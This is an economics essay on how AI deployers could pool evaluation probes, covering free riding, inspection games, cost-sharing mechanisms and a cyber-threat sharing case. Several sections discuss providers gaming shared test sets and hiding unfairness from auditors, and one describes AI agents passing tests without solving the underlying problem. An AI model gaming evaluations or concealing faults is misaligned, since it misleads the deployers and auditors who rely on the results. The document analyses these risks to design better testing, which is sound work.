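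Catalini and colleagues call this part of their paper a sketch and promise a full treatment later. They also derive a more conventional result, that a single firm's budget for checking grows with its liability and its use of AI, and shrinks as its systems become better behaved. The single buyer of probes behaves in the same way, since liability, AI use and system behavior all affect the expected loss v.

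An insurer that covered all ten deployers in full would have the whole $5 million at stake and would buy 461 probes to protect itself. The deployers would then have less reason to be careful, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Trout argues for a similar arrangement among companies that develop the most advanced models, with a single specialised insurer or a mutual covering catastrophic accidents. Trout works for an AI underwriting company that could profit from such a market, although the company did not fund the research.

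### Whether there is always too little testing

The underinvestment result of Esposito and Zhang for benchmark producers resembles that of Catalini and colleagues. A producer that collects only a fraction α of a test's value to society invests until

α·V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

where I is the investment, B the validity of the test, V its value to society and C the cost. For society as a whole α is 1, so the producer stops too soon.

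A deployer that buys probes for itself is in much the same position as that producer. One of ten equal deployers gets a tenth of the benefit, so its α is 1/10. If it also bears only half of its own loss, its α is 1/20. In the probe example, a buyer with a share α of the total benefit stops (1/p) ln(1/α) probes short of the efficient set. The shortage is 69 probes when α is 1/2, 230 when it is 1/10 and 300 when it is 1/20. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of free riders.

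Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a different conclusion in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may use some of it to chase a score that their owners don't value, such as by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Owners can pay for verification that makes this less rewarding. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits everyone.

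Pinter shows that owners "do not necessarily buy too little" verification, even though part of the benefit goes to others. Each owner expects verification to increase useful production, which it plans to combine with workers hired at the current wage. But if all owners verify more, they compete for the same fixed number of workers, so wages rise and each owner gets a smaller return than it expected. Without the common loss, a small coordinated cut in verification would therefore make people better off. But verification also protects everyone against that loss, and either effect can be larger.

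The result for the ten deployers still holds. In Pinter's model, each firm checks its own agents and no firm can use another's tests. The wage effect appears only when verification changes across a whole economy, so a pool of ten banks will not change programmers' wages. Pinter also finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification improves welfare. There can therefore be too little testing relative to the amount of AI in use even if owners do not underspend on testing the AI they have.

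Competition between deployers can, however, produce a similar reversal on a small scale. Suppose two rivals each expect to lose $500,000 from an undetected fault, and half of that is profit from customers who would move to the other, so it is not a loss to the pair as a whole. If they keep their probes to themselves, each buys 230 probes, although the pair would do best if each bought 161. If they share, each takes into account that a probe also protects its rival, which removes a chance to win customers. They buy only 161 in total, although 230 would be best for the pair. Sharing still saves the pair about $100,000, but rivals free ride more than deployers in separate markets would.

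### How people behave in experiments

Economists have long run the voluntary-contribution game with paid participants. In a typical version, each player gets some tokens every round and divides them between a private account and a common one. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the common account and shares the result equally among the players. The multiplier is large enough that the group does best if everyone gives everything, but small enough that each player does best by giving nothing.

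Players usually start by giving about half of their tokens. Contributions then fall over later rounds, though seldom to zero. They stay higher when players can talk to one another first.

So people give more than narrow self-interest implies, at least for a while. Most players are students with small sums at stake, and a procurement department may be less generous because someone there has to justify each purchase. The decline matters more to a consortium, because strong support in the first year is poor evidence that members will still be paying in the fifth.

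Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if donors care only about the total amount of a public good, the fraction of people who give falls towards zero as the economy grows. Giving to real charities does not follow this pattern, so Andreoni concluded that a realistic model must include other motives. A deployer might likewise contribute to impress a regulator or to keep safety engineers who want their work to be useful. Such motives could support a pool that in theory should fail, but they do not depend on how many probes the pool needs, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the efficient number.

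### A free service for sharing cyber threats

The United States has run a large voluntary pool of security information since 2016, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing. It lets companies and public bodies exchange *threat indicators*, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Joining is free. The table gives CISA's figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), one of a series of audits by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General.

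| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The volume of shared indicators depended on a few large contributors rather than on the number of participants. It collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them. It recovered in 2024 after a private cybersecurity platform joined in March. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

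This looks like the unequal-stakes equilibrium, in which one member supplies nearly everything. But the platform passes on data that its own customers contribute, so it may share more because sharing costs it less. A low cost and a high stake produce the same pattern, and the audit does not distinguish between them.

The auditors mostly blamed management. DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that the quality of the information had hardly improved, and attributed this to the small number of participants sharing indicators, late technical standards and too few staff. Only the first of these could be free riding. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found that most indicators lacked the context needed to act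 on them, and blamed limited functions, staffing again and external factors. The 2025 audit criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. The Washington Times (2024), citing another of the audits, reported that the federal agency left because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system.

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, which is evidence against free riding as the main cause. A free rider would stay and take what others provide, especially when CISA pays the running costs of about $1 million a month. More likely, many participants did not find the indicators worth the effort of staying connected. Those who gave feedback to the auditors for the 2025 report did call the service useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 participants approached.

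The slump of 2022 and 2023 also fits the voluntary-contribution game badly. In that game, when a contributor leaves, the others replace what it gave, up to the point that their own stakes justify. For two years, nobody came close to doing so. The remaining participants may have cared too little, or they may have had nothing comparable to offer, since an organisation can report only the attacks it has seen. A probe pool could have the same problem. If a hospital withdraws questions based on its own patient records, a bank with enough money cannot simply buy replacements.

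## How model providers respond to a probe set that many deployers use

The examples so far have taken a system's faults as given, but a provider decides how much to spend on preventing faults, and its customers' tests affect that decision. A widely used probe set can give the provider a reason to repair its system, which helps every customer, but it can also lead the provider to prepare for the probes instead.

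### How one test can protect every customer

Suppose a provider earns $40,000 a year from each of ten deployers that use the same system. The system has a fault that would cost $300,000 to repair, and a probe set finds it 90% of the time. If one deployer runs the set and leaves without telling the others when it finds the fault, the provider expects to lose $36,000 and has no financial reason to repair it. If the deployer shares the result and all ten leave, the expected loss is $360,000, which is more than the repair would cost.

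Nine deployers then get a sound AI system without testing anything. Ten separate tests would have put the same $360,000 at risk but cost ten times as much.

When a provider repairs a fault for everyone, free riding becomes more attractive, because even outsiders that never see a test report get the repaired system. The exception is a fault that affects only some customers, as when a reseller serves a cheaper model only to deployers that never test. Capability and safety faults are usually in the model that everyone uses, so the spillover is largest for capability and safety probes, which cost the most to make.

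Retailers that buy from the same factory are in a similar position. Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, compared retailers that audit a supplier separately with retailers that audit it jointly, split the cost and impose a collective penalty if it fails. When violations are very costly to the retailers, joint audits create enough extra value that the retailers can compensate the supplier and still gain. Similar results hold for retailers that share their audits, but under more restrictive conditions.

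### Why deployers may stop testing a provider that behaves

Once the provider has repaired its system, the test finds nothing, and the deployers would rather save the $115,000. But if the provider expects them to stop testing, it will not make the repair. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, with the deployers testing some of the time and the provider leaving the fault in some of the time.

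Suppose a fault in a provider's model would cost a deployer $5 million. A test that finds the fault 90% of the time saves the deployer $4.5 million on average when the fault is there, so a $115,000 test is worthwhile only if the provider leaves the fault in at least 2.6% of the time. In equilibrium, the provider leaves it in at that rate, however large the penalty. A larger penalty only lets the deployer test less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives this result for one AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it, and identifies it as the "paradox of penalties" from earlier work on inspection games.

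When a pool of ten deployers acts as a single buyer, its members have $50 million at stake between them, so the equilibrium rate at which the provider leaves the fault in falls to about 0.26%. If the ten decide separately whether to test, each with its own probes, and share what they find, the rate rises to about 9% in the example, because each counts on the others to catch the fault.

A deployer can avoid the problem by committing to test regardless of what it expects to find. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites work showing that a separately paid supervisor can restore commitment when the party it serves cannot commit, although the supervisor might then collude with the party it checks. A pool's host could be such a supervisor. The provider in the example makes the repair if its chance of being caught is above 75%, and a host that always ran 139 probes would raise the chance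 above that level. The probes would cost about $70,000, and the members would lose nothing to this fault.

### Several buyers monitoring one provider

Whether several customers test too much or too little also depends on how closely they coordinate. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, model two financiers who fund one entrepreneur. Only the entrepreneur sees the profit, θ. Each financier demands a payment and can also spend money on monitoring, which brings part of the profit to light. If their efforts are p₁ and p₂, that part is

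q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂,

which is also the chance that at least one of two independent tests finds a fault.

If the financiers merge into one, they monitor until

C′(q) = (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where C is the cost of monitoring, F(θ) is the probability that profit is no higher than θ, and f is its density. Now suppose that they share one monitor and split its cost, but set their payment terms separately. The right-hand side doubles, and they monitor more than a merged financier would.

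This happens because each financier pays only half the cost of monitoring. Each also collects only half of what the monitoring recovers, which should discourage it, but the other financier's response exactly offsets this. When one financier gets the entrepreneur to accept more monitoring, the other takes it as a sign of low profit and asks for a smaller payment.

If the financiers monitor separately and cannot see each other's efforts, they free ride. The model then has many equilibria. All have less monitoring than under a shared monitor, and some have less than a merged financier would choose. When profit is high, nobody monitors.

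A pool resembles the shared monitor if its members split the host's bill but negotiate their own refunds from the provider. The members might order more tests than they would as a single company, because each pays only part of the bill for tests that strengthen its bargaining position. Deployers that test privately are closer to the free-riding case.

However, "too much" has a narrow meaning here, because the profit in the model is fixed and monitoring only moves money from the entrepreneur to the financiers. Khalil and colleagues leave out any effect of monitoring on how hard the entrepreneur works, whereas probes can prevent real losses and lead the provider to improve its system. Excessive testing is therefore most plausible when deployers use tests to argue about price, and less plausible when they test for safety faults.

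### When gaming pays

*Gaming* a probe set means fitting a system to it so that the system passes without having the tested property. Gaming is an investment, unlike the accidental leaks that limited the size of a club, and its return depends on how many deployers rely on the set.

If gaming a shared probe set costs a provider $200,000 and gains it $40,000 for each deployer won, the provider breaks even with five deployers and profits with six. In general, gaming is profitable when the number of deployers exceeds its cost divided by the gain per deployer. A sixth member would save each of the first five less than $4,000 in shared costs. But it would also make gaming profitable, and gaming that works perfectly would take away the $450,000 of protection each of them had from the set.

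The table applies these figures to the provider with the faulty system and shows its annual profit in thousands of dollars. The amounts are illustrative and assume that every deployer leaves if the probes find the fault.

| Deployers sharing the set | Leave the fault | Game the probes | Repair the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | −100 |
| 6 | 24 | 40 | −60 |
| 10 | 40 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 600 | 500 |

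With ten deployers, the provider does better by repairing the fault than by leaving it, but better still by gaming the probes. In this example, gaming costs $100,000 less than repair regardless of the pool's size, so recruiting more members does not help unless the pool can also make gaming more expensive or less likely to succeed. If the pool replaced the whole probe set every quarter, for instance, each round of gaming would gain the provider only $10,000 per deployer and would not be profitable with fewer than 21 deployers.

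Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study a more general version of this problem, in which people differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can do better for show. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to game and less about their natural behaviour. Showing the actions to more observers can therefore leave the existing observers worse informed. If a pool tests many providers who differ in how easily they can game the probes, the results might likewise become less informative gradually rather than suddenly at the sixth member.

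### What a provider can hide if it knows the test

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) analyse an auditor that checks whether a platform treats two groups equally. The auditor also has some idea of what honest answers would look like, perhaps from a public data set, and suspects manipulation if the platform's answers differ too much from it. They prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest, as long as some possible system would pass both tests.

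The proof is short because the platform only has to pick answers that pass both tests. For example, suppose an auditor with an answer key tolerates 15 errors in 100 cases. A platform that knows the key can place its 15 errors wherever they make the two groups look most equal.

The same reasoning applies to a probe set that the provider has learned in full, but we can't infer from it whether cheating would be worthwhile for the provider. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also deliberately assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform receives all the questions at once and can recognise them. A deployer that mixes probes into its ordinary traffic would be harder to fool.

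Keeping the answer key private helps, but often not enough. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, platforms could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the sample to as many as 5,000 cases eliminated the hidden unfairness in only one of four settings, where the task was to tell whether someone was smiling. That task is easy, so the auditor could set a very low limit on errors. Private probes are therefore likely to work best on questions that reliable systems almost never get wrong.

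### Drawing tasks at random and renewing them

Even a provider that knows only which kinds of task a pool tests can neglect all other kinds. Truong, Wang and colleagues prove in *Strategic Evaluation* that if an evaluator does not know every task that matters, no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee the best result for society, because developers may train only for the selected tasks.

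They propose that the evaluator draw one task at random from those it knows, after the developer has chosen its model. The developer does not know what the evaluator has, so it prepares for everything that it thinks might come up. This can include tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most

4B · TV(μ, π),

where μ describes how much each task matters in real use and π describes what the developer expects to face. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task.

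Nothing is lost if the developer's expectations match real use, but with scores between 0 and 1, the bound can be uninformative once the distance between them reaches 0.25. The method also depends on the developer not knowing the limits of the evaluator's knowledge, because a provider that is sure a pool of banks tests only customer-service questions has no reason to prepare for anything else.

Repeated testing gradually removes this uncertainty. A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use several. Using k tasks per round divides the variance by about k, but the developer learns from each one. After t rounds, the loss is at most 4B·kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. If a pool drew 10 tasks a quarter from a total of 400, this bound would reach 9% of 4B after one year and 50% after ten. The real loss could be much smaller.

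Truong and colleagues show that renewal can reverse the decline. After each round, the evaluator identifies a kind of task it has neglected and shifts a share ρ of its testing to that kind. Apart from some random error, the part of the bound that comes from the original gaps is multiplied by 1 − ρ each round. With ρ at 10%, that part halves in about seven rounds. The new tasks have to fill gaps, because new questions of the old kind leave the same skills untested.

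Truong and colleagues also ran simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The simulations represented each AI system only by its strengths in eight skills. Without renewal, the loss kept growing. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of its testing each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely changed them, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

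Renewing the probe set may be harder in practice. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. A pool of deployers has an advantage because its members see failures in live use, which can point to gaps in the set. Replacing a tenth of a 230-probe set each quarter would cost about $46,000 a year at $500 per probe, or $4,600 for each of ten members.

### Private tests can also mislead

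In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market to see what happens when evaluators make their tests private. Six providers divided their budgets over 40 monthly rounds while 51 groups of customers chose among them. Language models made the providers' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules determined them in others. The main measure was the gap between a provider's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resembled what the benchmark tested.

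Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models and on nine in the fixed-rule runs. The switch widened the gap on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning in every language-model run and in at least 96% of the fixed-rule runs.

The private versions gave slightly different weights to the skills being tested. Clinical Reasoning mainly rewarded knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning. The simulated providers were better at reasoning, so their scores rose even though their systems were no more useful to clinicians. When the private versions used the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in only 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern.

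The simulation therefore gives better evidence about how to build a private test than about how providers respond to one. In the fixed-rule runs, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same systems with different weights. Dave and colleagues chose those weights themselves and present the results as hypotheses. They also say it is unclear whether the mechanism applies where business customers run their own trials, as deployers do. Still, a hospital that writes private probes should check that they reward the skills its work needs.

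### A shared core with private reserves

These results favour a mixed design in which all members use a shared core of probes, each keeps a small private reserve, and they pool the results. No published study appears to analyse this design for deployers, so the following figures are only illustrative.

If each probe has a 1% chance of finding a fault, a reserve of 30 probes has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of finding it. Ten reserves contain 300 different probes and together have a 95% chance. If the provider of the faulty system has gamed the core, its expected revenue from the ten deployers therefore falls from $400,000 to about $20,000. That is far less than the $200,000 it spent on gaming, so it would have done better to repair the fault. Gaming a single reserve would win only one deployer, so it is worth at most $40,000 to the provider.

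Pooling the results is essential because, without it, only the deployers whose own reserves find the fault leave, and the provider keeps about 74% of its revenue. The provider then makes about $96,000 by gaming the core, almost as much as the $100,000 it would make by repairing the fault.

Members can pool results without showing one another their probes. Trask and colleagues describe MLCommons' MedPerf platform, which tests medical AI on data that never leaves the institution holding it. Probes held in reserve can still leak to the provider, and they warn that this can happen by accident even when contracts forbid it.

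Free riding also recurs with reserves, which cost $15,000 each. If the provider has gamed the core and $500,000 is at stake, each of the first eight deployers would gain by making a reserve, but a ninth would save less than $12,000 by doing so. To get reserves from all ten deployers, the pool would have to require them.

Ten reserves also give more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a sound system 2% of the time, at least one will do so 18% of the time. Members should therefore confirm a failure with fresh probes before they all drop a provider.

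The 95% figure assumes that the probes are independent, both within each reserve and between reserves. Members that use the same consultants, public data or AI model to write their probes may all miss the same faults. Safety engineers measure this with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI audits. If a fifth of each reserve's misses had a cause common to all ten, the pool would find the fault 83% of the time; if half did, it would find it 63% of the time. Each reserve would still find 26% of faults on its own, so no member would notice the problem from its own results.

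Such overlap could be large. *Who Audits Whom* cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. If ten reserves were worth only two independent ones, they would find the fault 45% of the time. Judging answers differs from writing probes, but members that use similar AI models to write their reserves should expect some of the same overlap.

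Members can reduce the overlap by drawing probes from their own work, but reserves written for different jobs may not test for the same faults. If only three of the ten members test whether a system reads tables correctly, the pool has 90 relevant probes and has about a 60% chance of finding a fault in that skill.

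## Asking deployers what a shared set is worth to them

The examples so far have treated each deployer's stake as a known number, but in practice only the deployer knows how much it would lose from a missed fault. To buy the efficient number of probes, a pool has to ask its members about their stakes, and they may have reasons not to answer truthfully.

### What a single buyer needs to find out

A deployer that orders probes for itself knows what they are worth to it, but not what they cost the author to write. Suppose a set is worth $200,000 to the deployer, and the only author who can write it has a cost equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200,000. The deployer's best offer is $100,000, which the author accepts half the time, so the deployer gains $50,000 on average. The author would accept $150,000 three-quarters of the time, but the deployer's average gain would be only $37,500.

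Economists analyse such offers with the author's *virtual cost*,

q + F(q)/f(q),

where q is the actual cost, F(q) is the probability that the cost is no higher than q, and f is its density. The second term is the *information rent*, which reflects the extra profit that the buyer must leave to cheap authors so that they do not pose as expensive ones. In the example, the virtual cost is 2q. The deployer should buy whenever 2q is below $200,000, and an offer of $100,000 has exactly that effect.

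When several authors compete, the deployer does best to choose the one with the lowest virtual cost. If it can't tell them apart beforehand, that is the author with the lowest actual cost. Suppose instead that a freelancer's cost lies between zero and $200,000 and an agency's lies between $100,000 and $200,000. At a cost of q, the freelancer's virtual cost is 2q and the agency's is 2q − $100,000. An agency with a cost of $130,000 then beats a freelancer with a cost of $90,000, because its virtual cost is $160,000 and the freelancer's is $180,000. The deployer sometimes pays more than it needs to, but the risk of losing to the agency makes the freelancer bid lower.

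A low bid can also signal low quality. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) studies markets where better products cost more to make and buyers discover a product's quality only long after signing the contract. If costs are uniformly distributed, as in the freelancer's case, the buyer prefers the more expensive seller wherever an extra dollar of cost adds more than two dollars of value. It cannot just choose the highest bid, because low-cost sellers would then bid high too. Zhang's solution is an auction that accepts bids only within certain intervals. Sellers who would have bid in a gap between intervals all bid the same amount, and a lottery decides among them. Zhang's model is not about AI, but it suits probes because their faults may come to light late. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit of the broken tests.

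### Why members of a pool understate their stakes

A pool has to deal with authors in the same way, and it also has to find out what the set is worth to each member. It could ask each member for its stake, buy the number of probes that suits the total stake, and split the bill in proportion to the answers. If the ten deployers with $500,000 at stake answer truthfully, the pool buys 461 probes and each member pays about $23,000. If one member instead claimed to have nothing at stake, it would pay nothing, and the pool would still buy 450 probes, so that member's expected loss from missed faults would rise by less than $600.

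The other nine members have the same incentive. If all ten know one another's stakes and behave alike, in equilibrium each claims a stake of about $29,500 and the pool buys 177 probes, fewer than the 230 they would buy through voluntary payments. A voluntary contributor pays only for the probes it adds, whereas a member that reports a higher stake to this pool also pays a larger share of the bill for all the other probes.

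Fixed bills have the opposite problem. If each member's bill is the same whatever value the member reports, those that want the set may as well exaggerate its value, and those that do not want it may as well call it worthless.

### The pivotal mechanism

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if reporting one's value truthfully is a best choice. Edward Clarke found such a mechanism for public goods in 1971. Theodore Groves developed the same principle in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) for organisations whose employees have different information. *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) analyses its simplest use, a yes-or-no decision about one project.

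Suppose a bank, a law firm and a clinic could share a probe set that costs $90,000. It is worth $70,000 to the bank, $35,000 to the law firm and $15,000 to the clinic. The total is $120,000, so they should buy it.

The pool first assigns each member an equal share of the cost, $30,000. After paying its share, the bank would gain $40,000, the law firm would gain $5,000 and the clinic would lose $15,000. The total is a gain of $30,000, so the pool buys the set. It then checks whether leaving out any one member's report would change the decision. Without the bank's report, the total would be a loss of $10,000, and the pool would not buy. The bank is therefore *pivotal*, and it pays a further $10,000, equal to the net loss its report causes the other two. The law firm and the clinic are not pivotal, so they pay only their shares.

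The bank cannot reduce the extra payment by lying, because the amount depends only on what the others report. It could avoid the payment by claiming a value below $40,000, but then the pool would not buy the set and the bank would give up a net gain of $30,000.

The pool does not need the extra $10,000 to pay for the probes, but refunding it could reward a member for understating its value. If the three members split the money, the law firm could double its refund by reporting a value of $25,000 instead of $35,000. The pool would still buy the set, but the bank's extra payment would rise to $20,000.

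D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, set out the general rule. Each member receives

t = (the others' reported net benefits from the decision) − f,

where f may depend on the others' reports but not on its own. A member's own benefit plus t then equals the benefit of the whole group minus an amount it cannot influence. It therefore wants the pool to make the best decision for everyone, and the truth is what leads the pool to that decision. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet present earlier proofs that, under mild conditions, only rules of this form always select the best outcome and make truth-telling optimal whatever the others report. In general, such rules do not have a *balanced budget*, which means that the members' payments cover the cost without outside money.

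The surplus is not a serious problem for a large pool. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet cite a result showing that, for yes-or-no decisions, the imbalance can become negligible on average as the number of participants grows. With ten identical deployers and equal shares, nobody is pivotal, so there is no surplus.

A more serious problem is that the clinic pays $30,000 for something worth $15,000 to it. This violates *voluntary participation*, the requirement that no party who knows its own value expects to lose by joining. A different choice of f fixes this by replacing the equal shares with a charge to each member for only the part of the cost that the others' values do not cover. The law firm and the clinic together value the set at $50,000, so the bank pays the remaining $40,000. The bank's and the clinic's values fall $5,000 short of the cost, so the law firm pays $5,000. The bank's and the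 law firm's values cover the full cost, so the clinic pays nothing.

The table compares the two versions, in thousands of dollars.

| | Bank | Law firm | Clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the set | 70 | 35 | 15 | 120 |
| Payment, equal shares plus pivotal charge | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Net gain | 30 | 5 | −15 | 20 |
| Payment, version in which nobody loses | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Net gain | 30 | 30 | 15 | 75 |

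In the version where nobody loses, the members pay $45,000 and someone else has to cover the other $45,000. The shortfall grows as more members join, because each one has less effect on the decision. If the ten deployers with $500,000 at stake used this version, each would pay about $270, for a total of less than $3,000 towards a set that costs $230,000.

Both versions also assume that members do not coordinate their reports. With equal shares, the law firm could report $50,000 instead of $35,000. The law firm and the clinic would then appear to want the set even without the bank, so the bank would no longer be pivotal and would save $10,000. The bank could easily persuade the law firm to do this, since it would cost the firm nothing. Consortium members meet regularly, so they would have plenty of chances to make such deals.

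### Paying for expected harm

A pool can balance its budget if it accepts a weaker form of incentive compatibility, in which telling the truth is each member's best choice on average, provided the others are truthful too. Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet developed such a mechanism. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, call its transfers expected-externality payments. Each member pays the others for the harm its report is expected to cause them.

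Let g(r) be the total net benefit that the other members can expect when one member reports r. On top of its share of the cost, that member receives

g(r) − (the average of g over the other members' reports).

These transfers add up to zero. A member's own report affects only the g(r) term, so the money it receives from the others does not distort its incentives.

Suppose three deployers again consider a $90,000 set with equal shares, but each values it at either $70,000 or $15,000, with equal probability and independently of the others. The set is worth buying unless all three have the low value. A deployer that reports $70,000 changes the decision only if both others have the low value, which happens a quarter of the time. Those two then each pay $30,000 for something worth $15,000 to them, so together they lose $30,000. The expected harm is a quarter of that, or $7,500, so each deployer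 that reports the high value pays $7,500, which the other two split.

A deployer with the high value could save $7,500 by reporting the low one, but it would then miss a net gain of $40,000 one time in four, an average loss of $10,000. It therefore does better by reporting its true value. The budget balances whatever the members report.

However, a deployer with the low value expects to lose by joining. Three times in four, it pays $30,000 for probes worth $15,000 to it, an average loss of $11,250. It receives $3,750 on average from the others, so it ends up $7,500 worse off. It would rather leave, even if that meant never using the probes. The impossibility theorems for public goods show that this conflict also arises beyond this example.

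The mechanism also requires everyone to know what each member believes about the others, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's simplest version requires that a member's beliefs not depend on its own value. They call this condition very restrictive and prove that a weaker one is enough when each member has finitely many possible values. Deployers that use the same AI model probably violate the stricter condition. A bank that discovers how much a fault in the model could cost it has reason to think other banks are exposed too.

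Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, note that almost all studies of public goods assume independent private values. Correlated values could in theory make the problem easier, because a pool could offer each member a bet on what the others will report, designed so that only truthful members expect to do well. Yang and Yang consider such schemes fragile, so they look for rules under which no member would regret joining or telling the truth, even after learning everyone else's information. The best such rule combines the reports into a score. The pool buys if the score is above a high threshold, buys with a fixed probability if it is between that threshold and a lower one, and otherwise does not buy.

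The published setting closest to a probe pool may be the one in *Incentives and public inputs* by Groves and Loeb (1975), where a central agency supplies several firms with an input they can all use at once. The firms report how much revenue each quantity would bring them, and the agency chooses the quantity with the highest total profit. For deployers, the quantity would be the number of probes, and the revenue would be the losses that testing prevents. Their payment rule makes truth-telling an equilibrium but does not generally balance the budget. In *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information* (1975), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that the agency can achieve both if it knows each firm's beliefs about the others, though they note that not all of their results hold if firms can also misreport those beliefs.

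### Joining as a free-rider problem

These mechanisms take the set of members as given. If outsiders can use the probes or see the results anyway, each deployer also has to decide whether to join. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good*, model this as a two-stage game. Everyone first decides at the same time whether to join, and those who join then use a mechanism to choose and pay for the good.

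Suppose the ten deployers with $500,000 at stake play this game. To separate the decision to join from the problem of private information, suppose also that they know one another's stakes, and that members buy the number of probes that is best for the group and split the cost equally. The table shows each deployer's net gain compared with no testing, in thousands of dollars.

| Members | Probes | Net gain of a member | Net gain if that member leaves |
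|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 461 | 472 | 494 |
| 5 | 391 | 451 | 488 |
| 3 | 340 | 427 | 475 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
| 1 | 230 | 335 | 0 |

A member of the full pool nets about $472,000. If it leaves, it nets about $494,000, because the other nine still buy 450 probes and it keeps nearly all the protection without paying. Members also gain by leaving at every smaller size, until only one buyer is left. That buyer stays because nobody else would test if it stopped. None of the others joins it, since a second member would net $400,000 inside the pool and $450,000 outside. The pool therefore ends up with one deployer paying for all 230 probes, which is also a possible outcome of voluntary payment.

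Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, show that the problem is widespread. They study *Lindahl mechanisms*, in which each participant pays a price per unit equal to its own marginal benefit. In one of their examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of money and get benefits of 2 ln y and 3 ln y, respectively, from y units of a public good. If both join, they buy 5 units, and the first person's payoff is 4.22. If the first person stays out, the second buys only 3 units, but the first person's payoff rises to 5.20. If only the second person stays out, that person's payoff rises from 5.83 to 6.08.

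With benefits of this form, at least one participant always prefers to stay out when everybody else joins. A participant wants to stay only if its own β is at least e − 1 (about 1.72) times the combined β of all the others. A pool with one very large deployer might therefore keep that deployer but not the smaller ones. Saijo and Yamato also analyse the case where people prefer to spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on the good. In that case, everyone may be willing to join a small group, but nobody is willing to join a sufficiently large one.

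These results assume that one person's departure does not cause others to leave. Saijo and Yamato also calculate what happens if it does. In a group of ten identical people with logarithmic benefits, each person would still stay out even if they expected this to make as many as five others do the same, or as many as 631 others in a group of 1,000. The ten deployers have an even stronger reason to leave. A member of the full pool would stay only if it expected its departure to make at least eight of the other nine leave, because even two remaining members would buy enough probes to prevent 95% of its loss.

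### When the pool needs a minimum number of members

Participation works better if the good is all-or-nothing, because a member may then know that the project would fail if they stayed out. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) find equilibria with efficient outcomes in this case, and contrast it with Saijo and Yamato's model, where the amount of the good can vary and full participation fails.

The test for the altered copy of Devstral is an example. Suppose there are ten deployers like the two that could each gain $575 by splitting the 1,600 prompts, and only the full set is for sale. If exactly two share the purchase, neither wants to drop out, because the other would not buy the set alone. All ten deployers then have the protection they need.

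But the other eight pay nothing and net $1,375 each, so everyone would prefer to be among them. If the deployers cannot agree on who joins, each may instead join with a probability of about 16%, which is also an equilibrium. Two or more then join only 49% of the time. With three deployers, the figure is 76%, and with only two, neither has a reason to stay out.

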